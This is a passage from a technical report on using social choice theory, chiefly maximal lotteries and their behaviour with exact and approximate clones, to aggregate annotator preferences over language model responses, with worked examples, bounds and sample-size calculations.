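The grouping then depends on the procedure. Kuhn and colleagues compare each new answer with only one member of each existing group, which is safe if two answers that match a third always match each other. Zhang and colleagues compare it with a random member. Suppose only neighbours in the list match, and each new text joins the first group whose first-added member it matches. Reading the texts in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 produces three groups: {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5}. Reading them in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, 5 produces two: {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Putting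 every matching pair in the same group produces a single group that contains both *a* and *b*.

How real outputs are grouped also depends on the method. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering algorithms to 2,150 model responses to "Write a metaphor involving time." One found 42 or 44 clusters, depending on its settings, while the other two found five and four. Some responses also belong to several groups. In a separate sample of 750 responses about time, 132 gave a list of metaphors instead of one. A list that includes both a river and a weaver overlaps with responses about a river and with responses about a weaver, but those two kinds of response do not match each other.

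Exact components can also overlap, as the short, medium and long answers did, but composition consistency holds whichever component the analyst chooses. It isn't guaranteed for approximate groups, so the choice among them can change the result.

Finding the best grouping is also hard. Faliszewski and colleagues show that a computer can quickly list every set of candidates that a given number of voters rank consecutively, or divide the candidates into a given number of exact components. Dividing them into a given number of groups of imperfect clones is NP-hard, even if no group has more than three members, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. This hardly matters for twelve responses, but with hundreds a developer will probably have to accept an approximate solution.

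### How common exact clones are

Delemazure looked for clones in three collections of real rankings.

| Votes | Voters per profile | Candidates | Profiles with exact clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation groups | 5 | 4 | 943 of 2,581 (36.5%) |
| Figure skating | 7 to 9 | 14 to 30 | 22 of 48 (46%) |
| Scottish local elections | 43 to 2,905 | 3 to 14 | 0 of 1,070 |

The deliberation groups are the closest to annotation data. In each group, five people ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's opinions. More than a third of these profiles contained at least one pair of exact clones.

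Much of that figure comes from the small number of voters and statements. In a random ranking of four statements, a given pair is adjacent half the time, so the probability that all five voters rank the pair adjacently is 1/32. With six pairs, the chance of at least one clone pair is a little under 6/32, or 19%. Delemazure's simulation of random rankings gave 17.3%.

Agreement among voters, as well as similar wording, could explain the excess over 17.3%. Delemazure notes that the statements are often very similar, but also that many groups agreed almost completely on the ranking. If all five people submit the same ranking, any two neighbouring statements are exact clones, including the top two, however different they are. The high rate among skating judges also comes mainly from agreement about who skated well.

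Exact clones become rarer as the number of voters grows. If each annotator has an independent 2% chance of ranking something between two wordings, the chance that every annotator keeps them together is 90% with five annotators but only 13% with 100. Exact clones are therefore likely to be rare in a large annotation project, even among close paraphrases.

The Scottish elections had no exact clones, although parties often ran several candidates. Approximate clones were still easy to find, and the α of the closest pair in each election averaged 0.24. Of the 664 pairs with an α of 0.2 or less, 99.4% belonged to the same party. A low α among many voters is therefore good evidence that two candidates are really similar, while exact adjacency among five voters is not.

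### How often models repeat an answer

Language models often repeat an answer when a developer samples them several times. Zhang and colleagues drew ten responses per prompt from 20 models released up to early 2025 and used their classifier to count the distinct answers. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers per prompt and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76. The much smaller Llama 3.2 1B averaged 6.74, which suggests larger models are not necessarily more varied.

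In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to compare responses to 100 open-ended queries, with 50 responses from each model to each query. The average similarity within a model's responses to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

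These similarities overstate the repetition, since different ideas in response to one prompt already score about 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues still find some repetition after allowing for this, because pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. They also note that nobody has compared the models with people answering the same queries. "Time is a river" is a very old metaphor, so a model that favours it may simply be reproducing how people write.

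Counting ideas directly shows the repetition more clearly. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of the 750 responses compared time to, and 80.5% of them used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labeller could classify, and the ideas were about as varied as if there were 3.3 equally common ones. An agenda of twelve responses with only three answers, like the one about the manager, is therefore realistic.

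Asking models for more creative answers can produce more varied wording without clearly producing more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the embeddings of the pooled responses varied in almost three times as many directions. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance.

### How to test whether margins are equal

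Once a text test has suggested that x and y are the same, verdicts against the other responses can confirm or refute it. The main obstacle is sample size. If n annotators judge a pair independently and none calls a draw, the 95% margin of error for M is at most 1.96/√n. To bring it down to 0.05, the project needs

n = (1.96/0.05)² ≈ 1,540 comparisons

for a single pair of responses. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements per pair, far more than the three that they describe as typical of existing datasets. With 25 decisive verdicts, the margin of error is still 0.39.

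Testing whether M(x,z) and M(y,z) are equal requires even more data, because both margins are estimated with error. With separate annotators for each pair, estimating their difference to within 0.05 takes about 3,070 verdicts on x against z and as many on y against z.

Using the same annotators for both pairs requires far fewer of them. An annotator who gives the same verdict on both pairs adds nothing to the difference, and one who gives different verdicts adds 2 or -2. If a share s of the n annotators give different verdicts, the margin of error is at most 1.96 · 2√(s/n). For s = 5%, about 310 annotators giving two verdicts each are enough to keep the margin of error within 0.05.

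The test then runs as follows:

1. Choose the largest difference in margins, δ, that the application can tolerate.
2. List the responses outside the suspected group. For ten wordings of *b*, these are *a* and *c*.
3. Have each annotator judge both x and y against every outside response z. Put the questions in random order, with others in between, so that annotators don't simply repeat their first verdict.
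4. For each z, estimate the difference between the two margins, with a 95% interval.
5. Accept x and y as the same only if every interval lies entirely between -δ and δ. If an interval lies entirely outside that range, reject the match, after correcting for the number of intervals. Otherwise, collect more verdicts.

The fifth step guards against the common mistake of treating the lack of a significant difference as proof of equality. With 25 verdicts per pair from separate annotators, the margin of error for the difference can be as high as 0.55, so two responses could differ by half a unit and still look the same. Missing data can cause the same mistake. If nobody has compared either response with z, entering zero for both makes their margins equal without any evidence.

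When annotators all agree, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, so the analyst needs a different calculation. If none of 120 annotators gives x and y different verdicts against z, the analyst can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of the population would do so. If so, the margins of x and y against z differ by less than 0.05.

The same reasoning applies to a group of wordings. Estimating the margins of ten wordings of *b* against *a* and *c* separately would take 20 · 1,540 = 30,800 comparisons. If 120 annotators each compare all ten wordings with both *a* and *c*, and no annotator's verdict against either one changes with the wording, 2,400 comparisons are enough to show that the margins differ by less than 0.05. The result applies only to *a* and *c*, so a new answer to the question requires a new test.

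## How far the guarantees extend to responses that are almost the same

Cloning consistency and composition consistency give no guarantee for two wordings that narrowly fail to form a component. Halpern and colleagues warn that even an arbitrarily close copy can change a maximal lottery. Near-duplicates reduce the lottery's expected majority margin against other answers very little, but they can completely change its probabilities and therefore which answer it selects.

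### A bound on the loss

Suppose a developer has sorted the responses into clusters, where one cluster might contain all the wordings of one piece of advice. For each pair of clusters C and D, let N(C,D) be a common margin such that every member of C has a margin within e of N(C,D) against every member of D. For example, if the ten wordings of *b* lose to *a* by between 0.17 and 0.23, the common margin is 0.20 and e is 0.03 for this pair. If all the clusters are exact components, e is zero.

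Adding up the maximal lottery's probabilities within each cluster gives a lottery over clusters. Measured by the common margins, this lottery does not lose to any cluster by more than e, regardless of how many variants the clusters contain or what annotators prefer within them.

The bound is an original derivation, not a published result, so the full proof follows. Let P(C) be the total probability of cluster C, and test the lottery against a cluster D that has positive probability:

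1. Take the lottery's expected margin against each member of D, and average these margins with the lottery's own weights inside D. A maximal lottery loses to no response, so the average is not negative.
2. The part of this average that comes from inside D is the margin of a lottery against itself. It is zero, whatever annotators think of the wordings.
3. The rest comes from margins between members of other clusters and members of D. Each of these is at most N(C,D) + e, so the sum of P(C) · (N(C,D) + e) over all other clusters is not negative.

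Moving e to the other side gives

Σ P(C) · N(C,D) ≥ -e · (1 - P(D)) ≥ -e,

where the sum runs over all clusters other than D. If D has zero probability, the same argument works with any single member of D, because nothing inside D contributes to the lottery.

If e is 0.05, the lottery over clusters wins at least 47.5% of comparisons with any answer. The proof doesn't use the margins inside clusters, so a developer can enter zero for two wordings of the same answer that nobody has compared, and the bound still holds. It does use the margins between clusters, so if sampling error puts those estimates up to 0.03 away from the true margins, e grows by 0.03.

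The share of annotators who split a cluster, by ranking an outside response between its members, gives an upper limit for e. An annotator who splits no clusters gives the same verdict on every pair drawn from the same two clusters. If at most 2% of annotators split at least one cluster, the margins between two clusters differ by at most 0.04, so e is at most 0.02.

When one answer is clearly ahead, near-duplicates do not change the answers' probabilities. If cluster C has a common margin greater than e against every other cluster, each of its members beats every outside response. Any lottery that gave an outside response positive probability would lose to the maximal lottery over C's members alone, so C receives probability 1. An answer that wins 55% of the vote against each rival has a margin of 0.10, so variants of it and of its rivals can shift the margins by almost 0.10 without reducing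 its probability.

Without such a winner, the bound still limits the probabilities. An analyst can find the limits with linear programs that minimise and maximise each cluster's probability while requiring that the lottery over clusters lose to no cluster by more than e. In the original question about the manager, the margins were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and *a* received 3/5. With an e of 0.01, the total for all versions of *a* must stay between 0.55 and 0.65. With an e of 0.05, the limits are 0.35 and 0.81. Particular variants may move the total much less than these limits allow.

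### How a small loss can accompany a large change

Narrow majorities make the probabilities much more sensitive. Suppose that *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each with 51% of the vote, a margin of 0.02. Each answer receives probability 1/3. A developer then adds *a′*, a version of *a* that annotators prefer to the original. It beats *b* by 0.03 and loses to *c* by 0.01, so its margins against *b* and *c* differ from those of *a* by only 0.01.

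Since *a′* does better than *a* against every opponent, *a* now receives zero probability and *a′* takes its place in the cycle. With the new margins, *a′* receives 1/3, *b* 1/6 and *c* 1/2. The table compares this with a cycle in which every margin is 0.40 and *a′* again improves on *a* by 0.01.

| Margins in the cycle | Variant added | Both versions of *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | no | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
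| 0.02 | yes | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| 0.40 | no | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.40 | yes | 0.333 | 0.325 | 0.342 |

In the narrow cycle, *c* becomes three times as likely as *b*, although no annotator has changed their mind about either. Improving *a* also doesn't make its advice any more likely. Under the original margins, the new lottery loses to both *b* and *c* by only 0.0033, winning 49.8% of comparisons with each.

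If every margin in the cycle is m and the variant improves on *a* by d, the probabilities of *b* and *c* change by d/(3m), as long as d is smaller than m. If d is larger than m, the variant beats both *b* and *c* and takes all the probability. In the narrow cycle, an improvement of 0.03 would be enough for this to happen. Estimating a single margin to within 0.01 takes about 38,400 comparisons, which means that few annotation projects could detect the shift that halved the probability of *b*.

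Khalaf and colleagues proved that a variant cannot cause this problem if it does no better than the original against any response. But a variant that annotators prefer to the original can cause it, even if the variant does slightly worse than the original against all the other answers.

Suppose 200 annotators compare *b*, the advice to tell the manager now, with *c*, which sets out the considerations. A developer adds *b′*, another version of *b*. Ninety-nine annotators rank *c* above both versions, 99 rank it below both, and two rank *b* first, *c* second and *b′* third. So *b* beats *c* by 101 votes to 99, and *c* beats *b′* by the same margin. Before the developer added *b′*, the lottery always selected *b*. The new lottery depends on how the annotators compare the two versions.

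| Votes for *b′* against *b* | *b* | *b′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 to 101 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 to 99 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 150 to 50 | 1/52 | 1/52 | 50/52 |

In the last row, three quarters of the annotators prefer the new version to the old one, yet adding it cuts the total probability of the advice from 100% to about 4%. Only *b* beats *c*, and the lottery can give *b* very little probability because *b′* beats it so heavily. If the two versions formed an exact component, preferences between them could not affect the probability of *c*. Here those preferences determine whether *c* receives nothing or almost everything, although only 1% of annotators separate the versions.

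In the earlier example from *Distortion in Online Voting*, a new alternative raised the probability of an existing one from zero to 1/3. The case with 200 annotators shows that the new alternative can be a near-duplicate and that the increase can be far greater.

### How close is close enough

If an agenda has a unique maximal lottery, sufficiently close variants barely change the answers' total probabilities. As e shrinks to zero, the bound implies that these totals approach a lottery that loses to no answer, and there is only one such lottery. Brandl and colleagues show that profiles with a unique maximal lottery form an open and dense set. Almost every profile therefore has some tolerance for small changes, but the tolerance may be tiny, and in the narrow cycle a difference of 0.01 exceeded it.

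In defining robustness to approximate clones, Procaccia and colleagues let the required closeness vary with the agenda, while Halpern and colleagues require one level of closeness to work for every agenda. Both definitions concern rewards, but they could also apply to the probabilities of answers. If closeness means similar margins, a maximal lottery meets the first definition on every agenda where it is unique. It can't meet the second, because however small a shift in margins is allowed, some agenda has majorities so narrow that a shift that small changes the probabilities substantially.

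Both definitions fail when two responses tie exactly. If *a* and *c* tie, every lottery over them is maximal. If a developer then adds a version of *a* that beats *a* and also beats *c* by a single vote, that version gets all the probability, even with a million annotators.

When ties remain after a variant is added, minimising the sum of squared probabilities favours answers with more copies, as in the earlier example of a tie. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, point out the same problem with choosing the solution with the highest Shannon entropy, another measure of how evenly probability is spread.

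Changes in the annotator pool can cause similar jumps. Khalaf and colleagues give an example with three language models and two groups. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3, by a margin of 0.6 in each case. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 0.6. If 49% of the judgements come from English speakers, models 1 and 3 each receive about 49.5% of the lottery's probability. At 51%, model 1 beats both others and receives all of it. A developer who sees the lottery change after adding a paraphrase should therefore check whether the mix of annotators also changed.

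### One annotator can move all the probability

Delemazure proves that the problem extends well beyond maximal lotteries. His example has 2k + 1 voters:

- k voters rank *a*, *b*, *c*.
- k voters rank *c*, *b*, *a*.
- One voter ranks *a*, *c*, *b*.

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are any three candidates. Every voter ranks *b* and *c* next to each other, so they are exact clones. Only the last voter separates *a* from *b*, so α, the share of voters who separate them, is 1/(2k + 1).

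Since *a* beats each of the others by one vote, a maximal lottery always selects *a*. Removing *a* moves all the probability to *c* rather than to *a*'s near-duplicate *b*, because *c* beats *b* by one vote. With k = 500, this happens although only one annotator in 1,001 separates *a* from *b*.

Delemazure uses the example to show that no rule that names winners can be independent of approximate clones, for any α above zero, if it follows the majority when there are two candidates. Each possible winner leads to a contradiction:

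- If *a* wins, then *b* should win when *a* leaves, but a majority prefers *c* to *b*.
- If *b* wins, then *c* should win when *b* leaves, but a majority prefers *a* to *c*.
- If *c* wins, then *b* should win when *c* leaves, but a majority prefers *a* to *b*.

The argument extends to rules that return lotteries. Suppose that removing one of two responses separated by at most a share α of annotators can change a third response's probability by at most g(α). Removing *a* gives *c* probability 1, so *c* must already have had at least 1 - g(α). Removing *b*, an exact clone of *c*, gives *a* probability 1, so *a* must already have had at least 1 - g(0). These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so

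g(α) + g(0) ≥ 1.

Cloning consistency requires g(0) = 0. Any rule that satisfies cloning consistency and follows the majority when there are only two responses must therefore allow a change of 1, however small α is.

Random dictatorship avoids this because it does not follow the majority when choosing between two responses. Removing a response x changes the favourite only of annotators who ranked x first. Those who ranked its near-duplicate y second switch to y. Only annotators who separate the pair can switch to another response, so all the other responses together gain at most α. In Delemazure's example with 1,001 voters, removing *a* raises the probability of *c* from 500/1,001 to 501/1,001.

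Delemazure suggests that future work consider requiring that removing an approximate clone change a candidate's probability by at most some function of α. Random dictatorship meets this requirement with α itself as the function. Maximal lotteries cannot meet it with any function that becomes small as α does.

Composition consistency forces the lottery's probabilities to jump when the majority switches from one response to another, as the example with the short, medium and long answers showed. A developer therefore has to choose between that axiom and probabilities that change gradually for near-duplicates.

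The bound shows that the jump can lower the expected majority margin only slightly. With 1,001 voters, neither *a* nor *c* loses to any response by more than one vote. But a user who would have received *a* now always receives *c*, so if the two give opposite advice, a single annotator has reversed the advice that user gets.

Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement for two candidates that are near-clones. It must be possible to remove one of them without changing the result for the other candidates or whether one of the pair wins. The example with 2k + 1 voters meets this requirement, because *a* still wins if *b* is removed. Maximal lotteries can fail even this requirement with three responses. In the second row of the table for *b* and *b′*, *c* has probability 1/3, which falls to zero if *b′* is removed and rises to 1 if *b* is.

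Three well-known rules that are independent of exact clones also fail the weaker requirement for every α above zero, once there are at least four candidates:

- Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places.
- Ranked Pairs accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle.
- Schulze's rule compares chains of majority wins between candidates, judging each chain by its narrowest win.

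When there are three candidates and the profile has a single winner, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule meet the weaker requirement for every α, and instant-runoff voting meets it when α is at most 1/3. It is still unknown whether any sensible rule that names winners can meet it for four or more candidates.

### How often near-duplicates change the result

These examples rely on narrow majorities, so they don't show how often near-duplicates matter in practice. Delemazure tested four deterministic rules on the real rankings he had searched for clones. For each pair of candidates, he checked the stronger requirement that removing either one leaves the winner unchanged or, if the removed candidate had won, makes the other one win.

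| Rule | Deliberation, exact clones | Deliberation, α up to 0.2 | Deliberation, all pairs | Scottish elections, α up to 0.2 | Scottish elections, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant-runoff voting | 100% | 85% | 62% | 94% | 76% |
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% | 62% | 94% | 78% |
| Borda's rule | 91% | 71% | 54% | 84% | 72% |
| Counting first places | 91% | 73% | 48% | 84% | 66% |

The figures are the percentages of pairs that pass. Delemazure describes them in his caption as the proportions for which the rules "break" the axioms, but in his discussion he treats higher figures as better. The first column confirms this reading, since instant-runoff voting and Ranked Pairs provably satisfy the axiom for exact clones.

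Rules that handle exact clones correctly also do better than other rules with approximate clones, by 10 to 14 percentage points in the deliberation groups and 10 in the Scottish elections. Their pass rate rises as pairs get closer to being clones. The exact axiom is therefore a useful guide to how a rule treats near-duplicates, although it doesn't guarantee anything about them.

The deliberation groups are the closest to annotation data, but each has only five voters, so an α of 0.2 means that one voter separated the pair. That one voter can shift the difference between two margins by 0.4. Pairs in a large annotation project could have a much lower α. The Scottish figure of 94% comes from larger electorates, but it concerns politicians from the same party rather than texts. In the figure skating data, all four rules passed for every pair with an α up to 0.2, probably because most competitions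 had a clear winner.

In most of the failures in the deliberation groups, removing one member of the pair caused the failure but removing the other did not. Ranked Pairs met the weaker requirement for 96% of pairs with an α up to 0.2, and the stronger one for 83%. A likely cause is that the removed response was the winner and its near-duplicate was not strong enough to replace it. Conversely, when a developer adds responses, a slightly better version of a losing answer can become the winner.

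The weaker requirement is a poor measure of robustness, however. Instant-runoff voting failed it for 5% of deliberation pairs with an α of 0.4, but for only 3% of those with an α of 1, the least similar pairs. Delemazure explains that very dissimilar pairs often combine a popular statement with an unpopular one. Removing the unpopular statement rarely changes anything, so these pairs usually meet the requirement.

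Delemazure did not test maximal lotteries. Of the four rules tested, Ranked Pairs is the best guide to how they would behave, because it also selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The two rules therefore give the same result if there is a Condorcet winner both before and after a removal. When majorities form a cycle, Ranked Pairs may keep the same winner while the lottery's probabilities change, so a test that counts every change in probability would probably find more failures for maximal lotteries than for Ranked Pairs.

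### When similar responses have similar margins

The bound is useful only if different wordings of an answer have similar margins, and similar quality does not ensure this. Suppose a reward measures how much each annotator values each response. The effect of a small change in reward on the margins depends on how annotators turn rewards into verdicts.

Under noiseless choice, an annotator always selects the response with the higher reward, so a tiny improvement to a response can change its margin a lot. Suppose 35% of annotators strongly prefer *b* to *c*, another 35% strongly prefer *c*, and the remaining 30% value *c* more by only 0.01. Response *b* then gets 35% of the vote, a margin of -0.30. If a clearer sentence raises the reward of *b* by 0.02 for everyone, the remaining 30% switch to it. The new version gets 65% of the vote, and the margin rises by 0.60 to 0.30.

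The margin moves by twice the share of annotators who switch. If the annotators' reward gaps between *b* and *c* were spread evenly from -1 to 1 instead, raising the reward of *b* by 0.02 would change only 1% of the verdicts and move the margin by 0.02. Noiseless choice is therefore a problem mainly when many annotators are almost indifferent between two answers. The effect is greatest when all annotators slightly prefer the same answer, because one edit can then turn a unanimous defeat into a unanimous win.

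Under Bradley–Terry choice, an annotator who is almost indifferent picks each response about half the time. As in the earlier bound based on embeddings, raising a response's reward by d raises its expected margin against any other response by at most d/2. The same limit holds for the average over annotators, even if their rewards differ widely. In the example with 30% nearly indifferent annotators, the same improvement of 0.02 would raise the margin by about 0.003, assuming the other annotators' preferences are too strong to be affected.

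Noise keeps the margins close, but the probabilities can still change sharply. Improving a response's reward by 0.02 can move margins by up to 0.01, and a shift of that size halved the probability of *b* in the narrow cycle. The same shift barely changes the probabilities when majorities are wide.

Which model fits better may depend on the comparison. If annotators compare two almost identical texts, they may all notice a typo in one and choose the other, as noiseless choice predicts. The same typo may have no effect when they compare either text with different advice. This would create large margins inside a cluster while leaving the margins between clusters almost equal. The bound still applies, but a large margin inside a cluster can have drastic effects when the contest with another answer is close, as it did with the 200 annotators.

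The distinction also matters for methods that weight responses by textual similarity. The guarantee for Procaccia and colleagues' weighted reward model, as Halpern and colleagues restate it, requires win rates to change gradually as the text changes. When annotators choose without noise, win rates can jump even if every annotator's rewards change gradually, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

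A single round of verdicts often can't show how fragile a margin is. Halpern and colleagues note that one comparison per annotator is not enough to distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one divided evenly between strong opposing preferences. Both produce a split near 50%, but a small edit to a response could shift many verdicts in the indifferent population and almost none in the divided one.

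It helps to tell these cases apart if the developer asks the same annotators the same question again once they have forgotten their first verdict. Bradley–Terry annotators who value both responses equally contradict themselves half the time, while those with strong preferences rarely do. Consistent verdicts are harder to interpret, because noiseless annotators never contradict themselves, even when their preferences are tiny. To rule that case out, the developer has to show the annotators the edited wording against the same rival and count how many verdicts change.

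## What changes when the set of possible responses cannot be listed

Brandl and colleagues define an agenda as a finite set, but nobody can list everything a language model could write. Halpern and colleagues call the space of responses "effectively unbounded" and treat the candidates in a dataset as a sample from it. Whether a maximal lottery exists over the whole space depends on the length limit and on how margins change as texts grow or vary. A developer working with a sample needs to know how likely the next sampled response is to beat the lottery.

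### Texts of limited length

If a model can write at most 500 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the set of responses is finite and so has a maximal lottery. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^500 = 10^2500 different 500-token strings, and the linear program that finds the lottery would need an unknown for each one. Most of these strings are gibberish, but there are still far too many readable ones to compare.

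A uniform random choice from a short list of responses can do almost as well as a maximal lottery. Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) prove in *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* that for any ε > 0 there is a list of about π/(8ε²) responses, possibly with repeats, such that no response wins more than a ½ + ε share of the vote, on average, against a random entry from the list. For ε = 0.05, the list has about 157 entries, whether the agenda contains a thousand texts or 10^2500.

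The proof draws k responses from a maximal lottery and gives each draw equal probability. For a single annotator, all responses can be placed from worst to best along a line of length 1, with each taking up a length equal to its probability in the lottery. At any point on the line, the share of draws below it should be close to its position, and the largest excess of share over position is expected to be about √(π/(8k)). This covers every response at once because they all lie on the same line, and averaging over annotators gives the result. Zero-sum games in general have no such line, so k may have to grow with the logarithm of the number of options, which is about 5,756 for 10^2500 texts.

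The theorem can shorten a maximal lottery already computed over a large pool, but it doesn't help a developer find the list without one, since the construction starts from that lottery. *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) restates the result with a success rate. At least half of all samples of this size keep the error below 2ε, so a developer can redraw until one does.

### When one more detail always helps

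Without a length limit, there may be no maximal lottery. Suppose response r₁ gives one relevant detail, r₂ gives two, and so on without end, and every annotator prefers more details to fewer. Any lottery's probabilities sum to one, so for some n the responses shorter than rₙ have at least 99% of the probability. Then rₙ beats the lottery by at least 0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98. Since every lottery loses to some response in this way, none is maximal.

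Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, call this game "Guess the Larger Number". Two players each pick a whole number, and the larger number wins. Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, shows that an infinite win-lose game and every smaller game formed by removing options from it all have values, unless the original game contains a copy of Guess the Larger Number. Holzman also reports that Hanneke extended this result to bounded payoffs, which include majority margins.

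The problem can arise even when annotators disagree. An endless sequence in which each response beats all earlier ones by at least 0.02 has no maximal lottery either. But the sequence doesn't cause a problem if the agenda also contains a response that beats every response in the sequence, such as a short answer that most annotators prefer to any of the detailed ones.

With a length limit, a maximal lottery exists again, but the winner depends on the limit. If the longest permitted text has 20 details, r₂₀ beats every other response and receives probability 1. If the developer raises the limit to 40 details, r₄₀ receives probability 1 and r₂₀ receives 0, even though the annotators' preferences are the same. An analyst should therefore report the limit and check whether the responses with positive probability are close to it, because in that case the developer has in effect chosen the response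 by setting the limit.

Interest in further details usually fades, which makes the problem much less serious. Suppose half the annotators stop caring after the first detail, half of the rest after the second, and so on. Response rᵢ then loses to every longer response by a margin of 1/2^i. There is still no maximal lottery, because rᵢ₊₁ beats rᵢ and does at least as well against everything else, so moving probability from rᵢ to rᵢ₊₁ always produces a lottery that beats the original. But no response beats r₇ by more than 1/128, or about 0.008, so a developer who stops at seven details loses very little.

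In social choice theory, rᵢ₊₁ is said to cover rᵢ because it beats rᵢ and does at least as well as rᵢ against every alternative. Banks, Duggan and Le Breton (2002), in *Bounds for Mixed Strategy Equilibria and the Spatial Model of Elections*, prove that optimal strategies in symmetric zero-sum games use only uncovered options, even when there are uncountably many options. In the sequence of ever longer responses, every response is covered, so no maximal lottery exists.

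### When margins change gradually

A maximal lottery exists on an infinite set if the set is compact and the margins are continuous. This follows from a theorem Irving Glicksberg proved in 1952. Compactness means that every infinite sequence of responses contains a subsequence that converges to a response in the set. Continuity means that small changes to two responses change the margin between them only slightly.

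An embedding can place all texts in a bounded region of space, but that alone doesn't guarantee a maximal lottery for the sequence of ever longer responses. Among infinitely many points in a bounded region, some must be arbitrarily close together. If margins were continuous, texts that close would nearly tie, but in this sequence every longer text beats every shorter one unanimously. Compactness and continuity together therefore rule out endless improvement by a fixed margin.

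The limit of a sequence of texts may not itself be a text, so a maximal lottery could put probability on something that is not a possible response. This does little harm if margins are continuous up to and including these limits, because replacing each one with a close enough text gives a lottery over real responses whose largest loss is as small as the developer likes.

Margins are continuous under Bradley–Terry choice if rewards change gradually with the text, but under noiseless choice they can jump, as the typo example showed.

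Political scientists have studied the same difficulty in spatial models of elections, where two candidates choose positions in a space of policies and each voter supports the one they prefer. Duggan and Jackson (2005), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition*, point out that a candidate can hold a majority at every position in a converging sequence and lose it at the limit, because some voters become indifferent there. They prove that mixed equilibria exist if indifferent voters may split their votes in whatever way the equilibrium requires. Their result covers both candidates who want as many votes as possible, which corresponds to using margins, and candidates who only want to win. They leave open how far it holds when indifferent voters toss a fair coin. Annotation projects often count each draw as half a vote, which has the same effect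 as a fair coin.

The results for candidates who only want to win, which correspond to the direction-only lottery, are mixed. *Equilibrium existence for zero-sum games and spatial models of elections* (Duggan, 2007) proves that an equilibrium exists for three voters in the standard spatial model, but gives an example with nine voters that violates a key condition of its theorem. *Competition for a Majority* (Barelli, Govindan and Wilson, 2013) reports other simple games, with three voters and two policy dimensions, that have no value. It also finds that when the electorate is large, for almost all preferences, each candidate has a strategy within any chosen ε of optimal, however voters resolve ties.

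### Endless copies of the same answer

Infinitely many responses cause no difficulty if they are exact copies of finitely many answers. Suppose the advice *b* has infinitely many wordings that all tie with one another and have the same margins against *a* and *c*. An analyst can keep one wording of each answer and compute the maximal lottery over the three. Any other wording does exactly as well against this lottery as the one the analyst kept, so the lottery is also maximal for the infinite set.

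If annotators always prefer a further polished wording of *b*, no maximal lottery exists, but the lottery that uses one fixed wording of *b* loses by a margin no larger than the probability of *b*. In the original example, that probability is 1/5. By the formula for components, the lottery loses to a unanimously preferred wording by 1/5 · 1 = 0.2, so it still wins 40% of comparisons. It does not lose to *a* or *c*. If *b* had zero probability, endless improvements to its wording would not matter, as long as the margins against the other answers stayed the same.

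### The chance that the next response beats the lottery

In practice, a developer samples n responses and computes the maximal lottery over them. The following bound on how often a new response would beat that lottery was derived for this report and is not a published result. It assumes that the same model, with a fixed prompt and sampling settings, generates every response independently, and that each set of sampled responses has a unique maximal lottery.

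1. Draw n + 1 responses, and let *p* be the maximal lottery over all of them. Because the draws are independent and come from the same generator, each of the n + 1 responses is equally likely to have come last.
2. Suppose *p* gives a response x zero probability. Then *p* is a lottery over the other n responses and loses to none of them, so it is their unique maximal lottery. Since *p* doesn't lose to x either, x does not beat the lottery on the other n.
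3. A response can therefore beat the lottery on the others only if it has positive probability in *p*. If S responses do, the chance that the last one drawn is among them is S/(n + 1).

Averaging over all possible samples gives

chance that a new response beats the lottery ≤ E[S]/(n + 1),

where E[S] is the expected number of responses with positive probability in a sample of n + 1. With unique lotteries at both sample sizes, the two sides are in fact equal. If the generator repeats a text exactly, the analyst should merge the copies before computing the lottery. The bound still holds, because a text that is already in the sample cannot beat the lottery.

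If all annotators share one ranking, S is always 1, and the chance that a new response beats the lottery on a sample of n responses is 1/(n + 1), the probability that the last of n + 1 draws is the best. This holds even for the sequence of ever longer responses, which has no maximal lottery as a whole. After 99 draws, a new response has a 1% chance of beating the lottery on the sample, although infinitely many possible responses would beat it.

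In less orderly cases, the chance depends on how many responses share the lottery's probability. Brandl and colleagues report that this number averaged below four in Brandt and Seedig's simulated elections with up to 30 alternatives. At n = 29, the chance would then be below 4/30, or about 13%. If the average stayed below four in larger samples, 99 draws would bring the chance below 4%.

Sampling more responses doesn't always make the lottery harder to beat. Brandl showed that if the margins follow no pattern, the lottery spreads over half the agenda on average. A new response therefore beats it half the time, however many responses the developer has already sampled.

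If the maximal lottery over 30 sampled responses gives positive probability to five of them, 5/30 is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a new response beats the maximal lottery over 29 responses. An estimate from a single prompt is noisy, so it is better to average over many prompts.

### How paraphrases inflate the estimate

Cycles among paraphrases can make the sample look less complete than it is. Suppose 24 of 30 responses are wordings of one winning answer, and the majorities between these wordings follow no pattern. On average, about 12 of them receive positive probability, so a new response beats the lottery on the other 29 about 40% of the time. But nearly all of the new responses that win give the same advice as the responses they beat.

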